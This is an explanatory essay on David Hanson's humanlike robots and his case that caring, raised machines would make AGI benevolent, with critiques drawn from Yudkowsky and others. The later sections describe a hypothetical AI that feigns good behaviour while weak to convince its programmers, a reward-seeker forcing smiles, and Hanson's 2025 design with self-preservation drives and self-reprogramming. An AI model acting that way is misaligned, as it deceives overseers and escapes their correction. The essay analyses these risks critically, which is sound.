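# David Hanson's case for compassionate, humanlike robots as a path to benevolent AGI

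## David Hanson, his robots and how people respond to them

David Hanson, born in Dallas in 1969, is an American sculptor and roboticist. He founded Hanson Robotics and created Sophia, a humanoid robot with a lifelike face that has appeared on television and at the United Nations. Hanson argues that advanced AI will be safe only if it understands people and cares about them, and that building robots with human faces and characters is a way to achieve this. His argument depends partly on whether humanlike robots attract people or repel them, which researchers can test.

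Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. In its *Press Kit* (2019), Hanson Robotics looked forward to machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, and wrote that no one had reached AGI yet. Hanson himself also hopes for superintelligence, which he described in an interview with WIPO (2018), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, as machines that exceed humans in intelligence, creativity, wisdom and compassion. "Friendly AI" is an older name, common around 2010, for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity, and the Foresight Institute's *Will Building Humanlike Robots Promote Friendly AI* discusses one of Hanson's articles in those terms. Researchers today more often speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend or value.

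### From sculpture to robotics

Hanson came to robots through art. Ferber (2003) reports in a magazine profile, *The Man Who Mistook His Girlfriend For A Robot*, that he studied physics in Texas for two years before the Rhode Island School of Design accepted him in 1992. While there, he took a course in artificial intelligence at nearby Brown University. In 1995 he built a remote-controlled head, a self-portrait on a retractable five-foot stalk. It rolled from room to room while a hidden operator chatted with people through it. He told Ferber that he had always had in mind "turning a sculpture into a smart sentient being".

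Hanson worked as an artist for six years after graduating and ended up at Disney, where he sculpted theme-park characters and researched new materials. In 2000 he heard a talk by Yoseph Bar-Cohen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who was developing electroactive polymers, plastics that move in response to voltage and might serve as artificial muscle. In 2002, when Hanson was a graduate student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Bar-Cohen sent him a plastic skull and gave him a week to build a head on it. In February 2003 Hanson showed a much better head to a room full of reporters at a science conference in Denver. When someone there asked about his ultimate goal, he said it was a compassionate robot that would be a peer and a friend. He had this ambition more than a decade before Sophia. He completed his doctorate in interactive arts and engineering in 2007, with a dissertation on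 humanlike robots.

Hanson Robotics existed by 2005, although some accounts date its founding to 2007 in Dallas and others to 2013 in Hong Kong. *Upending the Uncanny Valley*, by Hanson, Olney and colleagues, gives a Dallas street address for "Hanson Robotics Inc", and the company's own publication list, *AI and Robotics Research*, dates that paper to 2005. Johnston (2011), in *A robot with a wink and a smile*, still placed the firm just outside Dallas, and UT Arlington's *Kid Friendly* (2012) placed it in the suburb of Plano. So 2013 marks the move to Hong Kong, while 2007 may record some formal step in Texas. The company's press kit credits the move largely to David Chen, a Shanghai-based investor, and also cites the commercial appeal of being near Guangdong's toy factories. Segarra (2019), in *Hanson Robotics Names Jeanne Lim As CEO*, called the firm four years old, so she must have been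 counting from its Hong Kong period.

Most of the robots are portraits or characters. The Philip K. Dick android of 2005 reproduced the science-fiction writer's face and conversation. The first version disappeared during air travel, and the company built another in 2011. Albert HUBO, also from 2005, put an Einstein head on a walking body from the Korean institute KAIST. Zeno, from 2007, is a two-foot cartoon-style boy. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt commissioned BINA48, a talking bust of Bina Rothblatt introduced in 2010. Sophia followed in 2016 and became by far the best known, and people disputed what it could really do.

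### How the faces work

A robot face has to deform the way flesh does, using motors small enough to fit inside a skull. The urethane skin on Hanson's earliest heads was too stiff and heavy for such motors, so he invented a foamed rubber called Frubber. Ferber reports that Hanson and an assistant mixed 970 combinations of ingredients before settling on one. Solid rubber stretches but resists squeezing. Frubber's pores let it compress as well as stretch, so it wrinkles, folds and bunches around the eyes and mouth much as soft tissue does.

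The 2003 head had 24 servomotors (small motors that turn to a commanded position and hold it) behind its skin, each pulling on the skin through nylon fishing line. Hanson placed the anchor points so that the pulls ran in the same directions as the major facial muscles, so an animator can control the face with the Facial Action Coding System, the psychologist Paul Ekman's catalogue of expressions broken down by muscle. The parts cost about $400. Hanson and colleagues estimated that the heads drew around 10 watts, compared with up to 3.7 kilowatts for the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's Repliee androids, which needed large external compressors. A light head that uses so little power can be mounted on a walking robot without a cable.

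The robots' eyes contain cameras. In the Dick android, software searched the camera image for a face, compared it with faces in memory, and moved the head and eyes so that the robot seemed to meet the person's gaze. The software followed the position of the face, which is simpler than working out where a person is looking. It could also classify the person's expression.

The Dick android shows what a robot "character" consisted of in 2005. Its personality came from searching Dick's own words. The team loaded the system with fourteen of his major works, four volumes of letters, and a stock of biographies, interviews and speeches. A speech recogniser turned the visitor's question into text. A statistical method called latent semantic analysis then turned the text into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. If the question had too little content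 for this method, a simple chatbot replied. Otherwise the program retrieved the twenty nearest answers from Dick's interviews, generated further candidates by other means, estimated how acceptable each would be as a reply, and played the best one through a synthetic voice in time with the lips. The android won first prize for open interaction at the 2005 conference of the main American AI association.

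### The uncanny valley

Most roboticists of the time thought Hanson was making a mistake. Their reason was a graph by the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, which plots the warmth people feel towards a robot against its likeness to a human being. Warmth rises as robots become more humanlike, but shortly before full likeness it plunges into revulsion. This plunge is called the uncanny valley, and after it warmth rises again to a second peak at the fully human.

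Movement plays a large part in Mori's idea of the uncanny valley. In 1970 he described a robot at that year's Osaka World Expo with 29 artificial muscles in its face, and observed that its laugh would look unnatural at half the speed. A small timing error could put a robot in the valley. Designers took this into account. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT gave her robot Kismet big blue eyes and an infant's expression but left it unmistakably mechanical. She told Ferber that a mechanical human face that looks slightly wrong is "disquieting", and that a realistic one that moves wrongly would be "doubly creepy".

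Hanson objected that realism has no single scale. A face can be right in shape and wrong in timing, or the reverse, and a curve with one horizontal axis can't show the difference. He called the theory "really pseudoscientific". He proposed instead that people grow more sensitive as a face becomes more realistic, but that a face at any level of realism can please or disturb them, depending on how well the artist has designed it. The 2005 paper calls this the "Path of Engagement". If this is right, artists could reduce unease by designing faces better, without making them cartoonish. Mori's own example of the slowed laugh fits this view, since the problem is the laugh's timing rather than the degree of likeness.

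To test the idea, Hanson and colleagues ran two web surveys. In one, people watched videos of two Hanson robots, a female head making expressions and a gesturing pirate. Of those who replied, 73% found both appealing, 85% thought they looked lively and not dead, and nobody said that human-looking robots disturbed them. In the other survey, people judged whether each of six pictures, ranging from cartoonish to realistic, was acceptable. On a scale from −100 to +100, the pictures scored +81, +81, +81, +70, +75 and +72. The team concluded that "there does not appear to be an inherent valley".

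That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The paper gives neither the number of respondents nor any description of them, and the people who made the robots also chose the pictures and wrote the questions. Calling a picture "acceptable" is also a much weaker response than feeling the warmth on Mori's vertical axis. Scores do fall by about ten points from the cartoonish half of the series to the realistic half, but without a sample size nobody can tell whether the drop means anything. The surveys do support the claim that some nearly human faces, designed with care, do not repel the people who see them on a screen. This refutes the view that every such face must fail, but it leaves open how often they fail and how hard the failures are to avoid, which were the questions that worried Breazeal.

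The paper also warns that if robots look human, people may assume they are as intelligent as humans and feel let down when they discover otherwise.

Later research partly supports Hanson. Introducing three studies of how people rate and behave towards a large sample of robots, Strait (2018) wrote that substantial evidence supports both the case for humanlike design and the case against it. A year earlier, in *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait and Floerke had traced aversion to two separate sources. One is atypical features, meaning parts of a face that depart from the human norm. The other is category ambiguity, the difficulty of deciding whether one is looking at a person or a machine. Good design can deal with atypical features, much as Hanson says. Category ambiguity is a bigger problem for his argument, because a face becomes harder to classify as it becomes more lifelike, at least until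 it passes for human.

Leaving some of a robot's machinery visible doesn't solve the problem either. Elizabeth Broadbent of the University of Auckland tested robot faces on 30 people and found that mixtures of human and mechanical features made them particularly uneasy. Yet a humanlike face on the robot's screen also led people to see it as more sociable and amiable, and as better able to think, feel and be conscious, as she told PsyPost, in *When It Comes to Robots, People Prefer No Face to an Eerie Face*. This second result bears directly on Hanson's hopes, because people attribute a mind to a humanlike face whether or not the robot has one.

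Reactions also vary with the audience. The Robot Report describes a small set of tests at the University of Jena in which older participants judged humanoid robots more favourably than younger participants did. Johnston, who watched Hanson present the Dick android to physicists in 2011, thought that lifelike robots tend to be creepy because a few minor faults of behaviour make them seem somewhere between living and dead. Hanson predicted at that meeting that within a decade people would meet a robot they mistook for a human.

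### Trials with autistic people

Autism therapy offered Hanson's robots a practical use and a harder test than a web survey. Many autistic people find faces difficult to read, and a robot can repeat an expression exactly, as often as a child likes. For roughly these reasons, *Affective robotics for autism spectrum conditions*, a paper by University of Cambridge researchers, proposed using a Hanson head called Charles to teach children to recognise emotions. A team at UT Arlington hoped that Zeno could help to diagnose infants and toddlers earlier than tests that depend on speech. Some of the claims went well beyond the evidence. Fred Margolin, chief executive of Hanson RoboKind, a related firm that was selling the robot, told CBS News that two children who had not been talking to staff began talking to it within ten minutes.

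Hanson, Mazzei and colleagues (2012) took a more systematic approach with autistic children and adults in *Realistic Human-like Robots for Treatment of ASD, Social Training, and Research*. They adapted exercises from applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small rewarded steps, into scripts for a robot to deliver. The exercises concentrated on labelling things and on joint attention, the ability to focus on the same object as someone else. The researchers observed behaviour, collected answers by questionnaire and iPad, and recorded participants' heartbeats. From the heartbeats they calculated a ratio between slow and fast variations in heart rate, which is a rough index of arousal.

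Participants accepted the robots, showed no fear of them and found them appealing. The researchers add that contact with the robots "may be more likely to increase social awareness". In the longer title of the conference version, Hanson and colleagues also claim physiological arousal and more engagement between people. Arousal is hard to interpret by itself because the heart responds similarly to delight and alarm. The researchers called their results preliminary and said that only further research could show whether the robots work in long-term training or therapy. The results are also a limited test of the uncanny valley. If autistic people process faces differently, their ease with a realistic robot is little evidence of how everyone else will react.

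In an independent 2019 study, *How the Realism of Robot Is Needed for Individuals With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, 23 autistic people aged 17 to 25 did one interview with a person and another with an android. They were keener to practise with the android, as Hanson would expect, but the more human it seemed to them, the less keen they were. Part of its appeal for this group may have been that it was not quite a person. The finding is only suggestive, since it is a correlation among 23 participants, but it runs against the assumption that more realism brings more benefit.

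### Robots as friends

Hanson's argument for giving robots human faces has lately become an argument for robots as companions. In the talk summarised in YPO's *Why Human-Like Robots?*, he calls a humanlike face one of the most powerful tools for building trust between people and machines. The organisers of another talk to the same network of chief executives, summarised in YPO's *The Future of Robotics* (2025), asked whether a robot could help solve a "loneliness epidemic" and promised a demonstration of Sophia making humanlike connections through games. According to the summary, Hanson aims for robots to be friends who collaborate and learn with people, not just tools. The summary clearly suggests that such friends would relieve loneliness, but it gives no measurement of anyone's loneliness before or after meeting a robot.

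A survey alone would not fill that gap. If one found that people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness than people who do not, this would not establish that AI friends make people lonely. Hours with a machine might displace hours with people, but lonely people also have more reason to look for a machine to talk to, which alone would produce the same pattern. So would a third circumstance, such as illness or a move to a new town, that both isolates people and leaves them with time to fill. AI friends could even do some good despite the correlation, just as painkillers can work even though people who take them are, on average, in more pain than people who do not. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, give a companion to randomly chosen lonely volunteers and withhold it from the rest. For Hanson's purposes, the companion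 would also have to be a robot with a face, because a survey about AI in general cannot show what the face adds.

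## Hanson's argument that caring, humanlike robots would make advanced AI safe

Hanson wants people to bond with his robots because he thinks the bond will shape what the machines become. His case is scattered across talks, essays and interviews since 2010, and parts of it have changed. Its strongest version has six premises.

1. Machines will probably gain general intelligence one day, and will then choose their own aims.
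2. A machine like that may be dangerous unless it understands people and cares about them.
3. People have to instil this care beforehand, because a machine that is already intelligent may refuse to adopt human values on request.
4. A machine learns to care much as a child does, by living among people who treat it with affection, and data alone cannot teach it this.
5. A humanlike face, body and character make such an upbringing possible, since people bond with them and the machine comes to share human experience.
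6. People will buy such robots in large numbers, and their money will pay for the research.

Hanson concludes that engineers should build humanlike robots now, while machines are still simple, and develop their capacity to care along with their intelligence. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI would agree that a powerful machine with no regard for people is dangerous, and that its makers should settle its values early. Unlike most of them, Hanson thinks the machine also needs a humanlike face and a childlike period of development, and that customers will pay for both.

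### Characters that pay for their own improvement

In August 2010 Hanson gave a talk called "Why Characters Are Key to Friendly A.I." at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference on the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence. It is his only talk in the organisers' archive, *Singularity Summit*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Hanson looked for a solution in storytelling, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had popularised the phrase "Friendly AI" and spoke at the same summit, looked for one in mathematics.

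By a character, Hanson means a machine personality with goals, moral traits and relationships, like a figure in a story. In his talk, he describes a feedback loop. People love characters, so they will buy robots that have character. Then they want better ones, such as a robot that remembers them or notices when they are sad. To meet that demand, companies have to fund research into how a mind understands and cares. The results improve the next generation of characters, which people love more, and the sales fund further research. In this account, the early robots only act as if they understand people and care about them, but after enough cycles the robots truly do both.

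Hanson's argument starts from a claim about human nature. He told Blodgett, a blogger who interviewed him at the summit, that people want robots to look, feel and sound human, and that asking them to think otherwise would mean rewiring how they think.

The loop is attractive because it gives companies a commercial reason to do safety research, which normally costs them money and gives customers nothing they can see. Here customers pay for care, so the research needs no regulator to require it or benefactor to fund it. But customers can judge only how caring a robot seems, and a robot that convincingly imitates care may sell as well as one that cares.

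Hanson also hoped to influence other robot makers by example, which could work even if Hanson Robotics never built an AGI itself. In *Sophia Robot*, the theatre director Thomas Riccio (2021) recalls writing personalities for the early robots from 2005. He and Hanson thought that whoever established social robots first would set a precedent for the field. They hoped that robots made in a spirit of compassion and humility would counteract popular fiction, which mostly showed robots replacing, enslaving or exterminating people.

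### Raising machines before they "awaken"

In 2011 Hanson wrote "Why We Should Build Humanlike Robots" for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. His scientific reason was that builders of a humanlike robot have to make speech recognition, grasping, navigation, perception and models of the brain work together. He also gave a moral reason. In the passages that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he warned that intelligent machines may eventually be dangerous "if we do not humanize" them.

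He argued that before machines "awaken", or gain "creative, free, adaptive general intelligence", they must already understand people deeply and feel compassion for them if they are to be safe. They must also appreciate human values, be our friends, and express their feelings in ways that people can understand. A robot's face could therefore serve safety as well as charm, because people could notice problems early if its expressions reflected what was going on inside the machine.

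Hanson admitted that no robot yet had love or compassion, but he thought the work of developing them could not wait. Once machines are truly smart, he wrote, it will be too late to ask them to suddenly adopt our values. He didn't explain why, but one good reason is that a machine will judge any request to change its values by the values it already has. If it is indifferent to people, it has no motive to agree, and if it is also very capable, nobody can force it to change.

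Hanson's reasoning does not require his essay's claim that cooperation and peace with such machines are possible "only if they have humanlike character". The claim implies that no machine without a humanlike character could be safe, and he offered no argument for that. The Foresight Institute concluded more modestly that the problem is important enough to justify trying several paths, and that humanlike robots may be one of them. Hanson's argument is stronger in this form because it would still hold if another path were found.

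Ford (2013), in *Genius Machines*, reports that Hanson was working with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on robotic toddlers. They intended to combine Hanson's software with OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. Hanson expected that people would one day consider machines of equal or greater intelligence "family members".

### Learning as babies do

Hanson explained how a machine might learn to care in *Why the world needs benevolent robots that can learn to love*, a 2017 essay for the South China Morning Post. He argued that an AI needs the right data as well as the right algorithms to understand people, and that data from the web won't do because babies learn by physically handling the world and through face-to-face contact with people. Babies deprived of company suffer and fail to develop properly. So he proposed giving biologically inspired algorithms a social life and a body with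 many sensors. People have an innate preference for faces, so they would interact more richly with a robot that had a pleasing, expressive one. He expected such machines to become smarter faster and to grow up "socially well adjusted".

Children need company, but the comparison doesn't show that company is enough, because babies are also born ready to form attachments. The main objection to Hanson's argument is that a machine without this inborn readiness might not respond to affection in the same way.

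Hanson wanted robots to learn both the love between friends and family members and agape, a Greek word that he glossed as "higher love" and that Christian writers use for selfless love towards everyone. A robot that loved only its own household might lie or steal for it, as people sometimes do for their relatives, whereas a robot with agape would love everyone equally. Hanson wrote that this higher love would "assure a benevolent AI". His claim that love is enough to guarantee peace with machines is much bolder than his 2011 claim that such peace requires humanlike character. He did not explain how a robot raised in one family would get from loving that family to loving everybody.

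On a panel at a Forbes conference in Hong Kong, Hanson described the alternative as machines treated as "indentured servants" in a back-room server farm, crunching data for stock predictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Lifelike robots are not enough*. He compared them to feral creatures and said they would be hard to control if they became intelligent. In his view, machines that had a relationship with people would work with them instead.

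Hanson thought the good outcome was uncertain. Pressman (2017), in *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe*, reports that he told a Fortune conference in Guangzhou that December that superintelligent machines are coming but may or may not be friendly. He warned that developers racing for breakthroughs may neglect to make them benevolent. "We may not survive the next century," he added, with AI causing some catastrophes and possibly solving others. He thought it irresponsible to wait for proof of doom before acting. He also said that a benevolent superintelligence must understand the consequences of its actions on the scale of a civilisation. This requirement is sensible, because a machine that cares about people but has poor judgement could do enormous harm.

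By the following year, Hanson was talking about designing values into AI as well as teaching them. In the WIPO interview, he told Jewell (2018) that some "species of superintelligence" might not serve the survival of life on the planet. Engineers therefore have to "wire the system", he said, to value the long-term survival of humans and the biome, along with creativity, joy and human fulfilment. He also said AI should set off a dopamine-reward cycle in people so that they come to want truth, survival, creativity and the greater good. Such a system would give its designers a great deal of power over what people want.

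### Goertzel's companion argument

In the AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*, Goertzel, who became chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, recalls that he and Hanson both wanted benevolent AGI when they met, around 2007. Goertzel was looking for an abstract algorithm that would let a machine internalise the patterns of human values, while Hanson wanted "computational compassion" from a machine that looks people in the eye, makes them love it and loves them back. Goertzel came to think that the best way to make AGI more likely to be benevolent was to treat it as people treat their children, by doing kind and useful things alongside it.

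He developed this argument in an undated essay on the Hanson Robotics website about how human values could survive the Technological Singularity. He argues that governments will not ban AI, because it is too valuable and because corporations and decentralised networks are developing it. The remaining task is to give AI human values. Lists of rules have failed to do this because human values are a complex system of habits, responses and judgements that nobody has managed to condense. One alternative is to connect brains directly to computers, but nobody knows when the technology will be ready. The other is for AI to absorb values by sharing people's emotional and practical lives.

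Goertzel imagines a household robot watching a child react when the cat drags in an injured bird, or a parent respond when one child hits another. In a hospital, a nurse might ask a robot to explain calmly to an elderly patient that something the patient believes is a delusion. The robot would see how people make real moral judgements in such episodes. Millions of robots would then use SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that Goertzel and Hanson co-founded, to pool what they had learned. They could share moral insights directly, whereas people pass them on slowly through language. Once the AI had learned a core of values this way, it could extend them to new cases by inference.

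Hanson considers whether a phone app could do the same job, but objects that phones spend much of their time in pockets, cannot move around or pick things up, and don't give people the feeling of dealing with a being like themselves. Only the last objection calls for a humanlike robot, because a box on wheels with an arm would overcome the others.

Goertzel cites one experiment as a step towards this future. *Loving AI* describes this pilot study, which he and Hanson ran in Hong Kong in September 2017 with the Institute of Noetic Sciences, a Californian organisation that studies consciousness. They wanted Sophia to interact with people in loving ways and to promote their self-understanding, and the paper calls the pilot "an exciting success" in qualitative terms. Goertzel writes in his essay that some participants found Sophia's guided meditations transformative, and that the results showed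 a statistically significant benefit overall. But a benefit to the participants is not evidence that Sophia's software absorbed any of their values, as Goertzel's argument requires.

His experience at the company also counts against the 2010 feedback loop. He said on the podcast that for an AGI project he would have built a robot toddler that learned language from what it saw. Sophia instead had to chat about sports, the weather or whatever conference it was attending, which pushed the engineers towards hand-written rules. The public wanted a fluent celebrity robot, and building one took effort away from the kind of learning that was supposed to produce care.

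### Rights for awakened machines

If machines do awaken, people will have to decide how to treat them. Hanson took up this question in 2018 in a paper called "Entering the Age of Living Intelligence Systems and Android Society". It came out to mark the launch of *Detroit: Become Human*, a PlayStation 4 game in which androids try to establish their own rights. The Independent's *Robots will have civil rights by 2045* and Christian Today's *Sophia robot creator predicts humans will be marrying androids by 2045* give its forecasts:

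| Year | Hanson's forecast |
|---|---|
| 2029 | AI matches the general intelligence of a one-year-old child |
| 2031 | AI can serve in the military and emergency services |
| 2035 | Androids surpass nearly everything that humans can do |
| 2038 | Androids start a "Global Robotic Civil Rights Movement" |
| 2045 | Androids gain full civil rights, first in the United States, and can marry, own land and vote |

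Neither outlet reports any method behind the dates, and given the occasion, the timeline is best taken as a scenario. Hanson expected lawmakers and corporations to suppress the "emotional maturity" of machines so that people could feel safe. He also expected demand for more capable machines to make them increasingly complex, until robots "awaken and insist on their rights". On his premises, the suppression would be a serious mistake because intelligent machines become safe through emotional growth.

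He has since given a philosophical argument for treating AI as a potential person. In Buddhistdoor Global's *The Potential of Personhood*, he used Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia to ask who should count as a person. He said that infants lack the mental depth of adults, yet people rightly treat them as persons because they can develop it, and that AI may have a similar potential. The analogy is strained, since infants ordinarily grow into adults and nobody has seen a machine develop in that way.

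He also offered something like Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet because a believer risks little and may gain everything. Nobody knows whether AI will ever be conscious and capable of compassion. If people assume that it will, they will prepare to nurture it and expose it to love, and Hanson thinks they have "nothing to lose" by doing so. But they could lose something if they gave rights and resources to machines that feel nothing at the expense of beings that do feel.

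In the same interview, Hanson distinguished AI that simulates compassion, which he considers useful, from AI that has it. His larger aim is genuine compassion, but he conceded that he does not know when "or even whether" anyone can achieve it.

### "Super wisdom" and existential pattern ethics

Hanson had shifted his emphasis towards biology and wisdom by the time he was interviewed on film at AGI-24, a research conference on AGI. Machine Learning Street Talk released the interview on 10 September 2024 as *David Hanson's Vision for Sentient Robots*. He argued for building biological drives and compassion into AI, and discussed giving it agency and flexible desires. A drive is a standing motive, such as hunger or curiosity, that gives an animal reasons to act without instructions. He also said the goal should be "super wisdom" and not just superintelligence, meaning AI that embodies the best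 of humanity while going beyond present human limits. He had made the same demand in Guangzhou, but without that name for it.

Hanson proposed "existential pattern ethics" as a basis for the morality of such machines, according to Machine Learning Street Talk. He does not appear to have published a full statement of it, so any definition is a reconstruction. In the WIPO interview, he described life and creativity as patterns that emerge when the conditions of a system are just right, and he wanted AI to value the long-term survival of humans and the biome. Together, these remarks suggest an ethics that judges an action by whether it helps living and thinking patterns survive and develop. This would give a machine goals as well as things to avoid, but it would not settle the choices between conflicting patterns that a superintelligence would constantly face, such as whether to move a village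 to save a forest.

### From upbringing to built-in drives

Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Sentience Quest* (May 2025), where they invite other researchers to help build "Artificial Generally Intelligent Lifeforms". They worry that systems which only optimise an objective, with no felt consequences or social drives, might act unpredictably or with indifference to people. Their design follows three principles, which they call Live, Love and Learn. "Live" means that the system maintains itself and pursues its own goals. "Love" covers reading social cues, cooperating and potentially aligning with human values. "Learn" includes changes in the system's motives as it gains experience.

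In the proposed robot, software modules called drivers monitor sensor data and turn needs into goals. A fast layer of fixed rules handles reflexes and basic emotional reactions, while a slower layer deliberates using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A language model also interprets each situation and updates numbers that represent the robot's emotions, and these numbers influence what the robot notices and does. Another module, the Story Weaver, combines all this into a continuing life story, with a diary the robot can consult later.

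The new design departs from Hanson's earlier case in several ways. In 2017 he stressed what a machine would learn from people, but now some of the motives for social bonding are built in. That partly addresses the point that babies are born ready to attach. The humanlike body has become optional, since Hanson and colleagues allow that the AI could learn in a rich virtual world instead of a robot. Hanson had also dismissed web data as a way of teaching machines to understand people, but the new design relies on language models, which learn largely from web text, to interpret emotions and manage goals. Language models don't fit his 2018 timeline either, in which machines would pass through infancy before overtaking adults, because the team credits them with sophisticated reasoning although they never went through such a stage.

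The claim about safety is also more cautious. Hanson wrote "only if" in 2011, but he and his colleagues now write that AI capable of care "could be crucial". Yet they would give the machine far more freedom. It would decide its own interests, reprogram itself and learn to survive "in the wild", and its drives would include self-preservation. Such a machine might alter its concern for people, but the paper has no mechanism to prevent this and leaves safety protocols to a future working group. The abstract mentions a "SuperGood" principle that may keep developers and machines aligned, but the paper never defines it.

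There is also little evidence yet that the design works. Hanson and colleagues call their early results promising and describe tests of cooperation, adaptation and persistence, but they give no scores. They concede that near-term prototypes are unlikely to have subjective awareness, and that it is hard to tell emergent behaviour from sophisticated programming. In his talk to YPO the same year, Hanson still described the goal as wiser, more compassionate AI that serves the betterment of all life.

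Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since made care central to AI safety too. In August 2025 he proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts", and he returned to the idea in a lecture in Vienna in 2026. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), researchers try to express it in theorems about neural networks. They want the network to learn a disposition to care that its own reward cannot later change, a protection that Hanson's self-reprogramming machine lacks. Hinton also reverses Hanson's parent and child roles. Hanson casts people as the parents and the machine as a child who will outgrow them, so safety depends on whether its affection lasts into adulthood. Hinton casts the machine as the mother, already the stronger of the two, and people as the infant she looks after.

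## Would a humanlike form and upbringing give an AI humane values?

Hanson's proposal combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. He claims that affection and good company would teach a machine humane values, and that the machine needs a body to learn them. He also assumes that a machine that understands people and is warm towards them will treat them well.

### Is upbringing enough?

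In 2008, two years before Hanson's talk on characters, Yudkowsky made the main objection to raising a machine like a child. He retold a story from an old science-fiction series in which the heroes capture an enemy ship that can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. They pry off the lever that controls the effect and take it back to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality a lever does nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought people who want to give an AI loving parents make the same mistake, which he called the detached lever fallacy. Parents' love affects children because children evolved to respond to it.

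He borrowed a point from biology to explain why people overlook this machinery. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more complex genes than one whose coat is always thick, because it also has to sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Someone who sees only the cold and then the fur may think the weather alone explains the change. Likewise, people see a child receive kindness and become kind, and miss the inherited response in between. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages turn it into a creole, a true language with a grammar that the jumble lacked.

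Yudkowsky thought that an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would still want only that after the most loving childhood. He agreed with a reader that a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it, but added that the effect would depend on how its programmers had built the young AI to respond. He also thought it would be easier to program a machine to be nice unconditionally than to program one to become nice if its parents are good.

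That last claim looks weaker today. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing emotional responses line by line, but developers now train large neural networks, which pick up many responses from human examples. A language model usually answers a friendly message in a friendly way because it has learned from human conversation. A machine might therefore get some of the missing machinery from data about people. But it might have learned only how affectionate people talk, and showing it more affection would not reveal which of the two had happened.

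Hanson can reply that he wants to give robots humanlike machinery as well as a loving upbringing. In his 2011 article, excerpted by the Foresight Institute, he called humanlike robots "the apex of bio-inspired engineering", and in 2017 he wanted them to learn using "bio-inspired" algorithms. The software for his pilot study with Sophia that year included a model of motivation and emotion, and his 2025 design has built-in social drives.

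This is a good reply, but it makes safety depend heavily on the people who design the drives. Human social instincts evolved over millions of years of trial and error and include resentment, jealousy and favouritism as well as love. Engineers would have to choose which ones to copy without fully understanding how any of them work. They would also have to make those instincts work in a very different kind of creature. A child depends on its parents for many years, which gives attachment time to form and a reason to last. A machine that became more capable than its human family within months would have no such dependence.

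In 2001, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed a way for machines to learn what people want by watching their reactions. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would receive a reward when people were happy. Yudkowsky (2008) objected in *Magical Categories* that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

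Yudkowsky answered that the machine could distinguish the two and still classify both as smiles. Training examples never fully determine where a category ends. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is compatible with a vast number of these ways to sort, and how the machine generalises determines which one it adopts.

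He illustrated this with a story he warned might not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

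A machine that seeks smiles could be dangerous even if it has exactly the right concept of a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to have turned out well. Once it is powerful, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles. One reader of the essay added that a weak AI might also behave well on purpose, to persuade its programmers that it had absorbed their values.

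Hibbard was partly right, since a current language model can easily explain why a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person. But a machine may know what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Yudkowsky was criticising Hibbard, not Hanson, but the problem applies to Hanson's plan too, because his robots read faces and, in his feedback loop, customers reward the robots that please them. Hanson also wants to instil care while machines are still simple, when their good behaviour is the weakest evidence of how they would use power.

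### Does an AI need a body?

Hanson's objection to web data in 2017 concerned intelligence as well as social development. He argued that algorithms could not "get really smart" on it. He also wrote that making machines "truly alive" was key to generalising artificial intelligence.

The language models of 2026 show that his claim about intelligence was wrong. Hanson treated the way babies learn as though it were the only way a mind could learn, but these models learned largely from text rather than by handling objects, and they can write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems. Nobody has shown that they are alive in Hanson's sense of being self-sufficient, feeling and aware, yet they can apply what they have learned to a wide range of new problems.

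Hanson's claim still has some merit. Besides web text, developers train models on people's judgements of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. The text was written by people with bodies, who described what it is like to be hungry or to carry a sleeping child, so language models have learned indirectly from bodily experience. A robot that folds laundry also needs data about movement and touch, which text mostly lacks. A body, or a good simulation of one, may be necessary for physical skill even though it is unnecessary for mathematics.

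None of this tests his claim about social development, because a machine can be brilliant at mathematics and still indifferent to people. But the spread of chatbots counts against one of his reasons for giving AI a humanlike body, which was that people would bond with it more readily. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that millions of people use AI for advice, therapy and companionship, and that services such as Replika and Character.ai design their chatbots for friendship and romantic intimacy. People already have plenty of intimate conversations with chatbots that have no physical body, though a robot's face may deepen the bond.

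A face might still change what the machine learns from that conversation. To find out, researchers could give two copies of the same learning system the same amount of human company, one through a robot and one through a screen. They would then have to test both copies in new situations where treating someone well made a task harder to complete.

AI companies now use character training, also called persona training, to shape their models' personalities without giving them bodies. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", as set out in its February 2025 Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior. They report that Anthropic wants its models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users.

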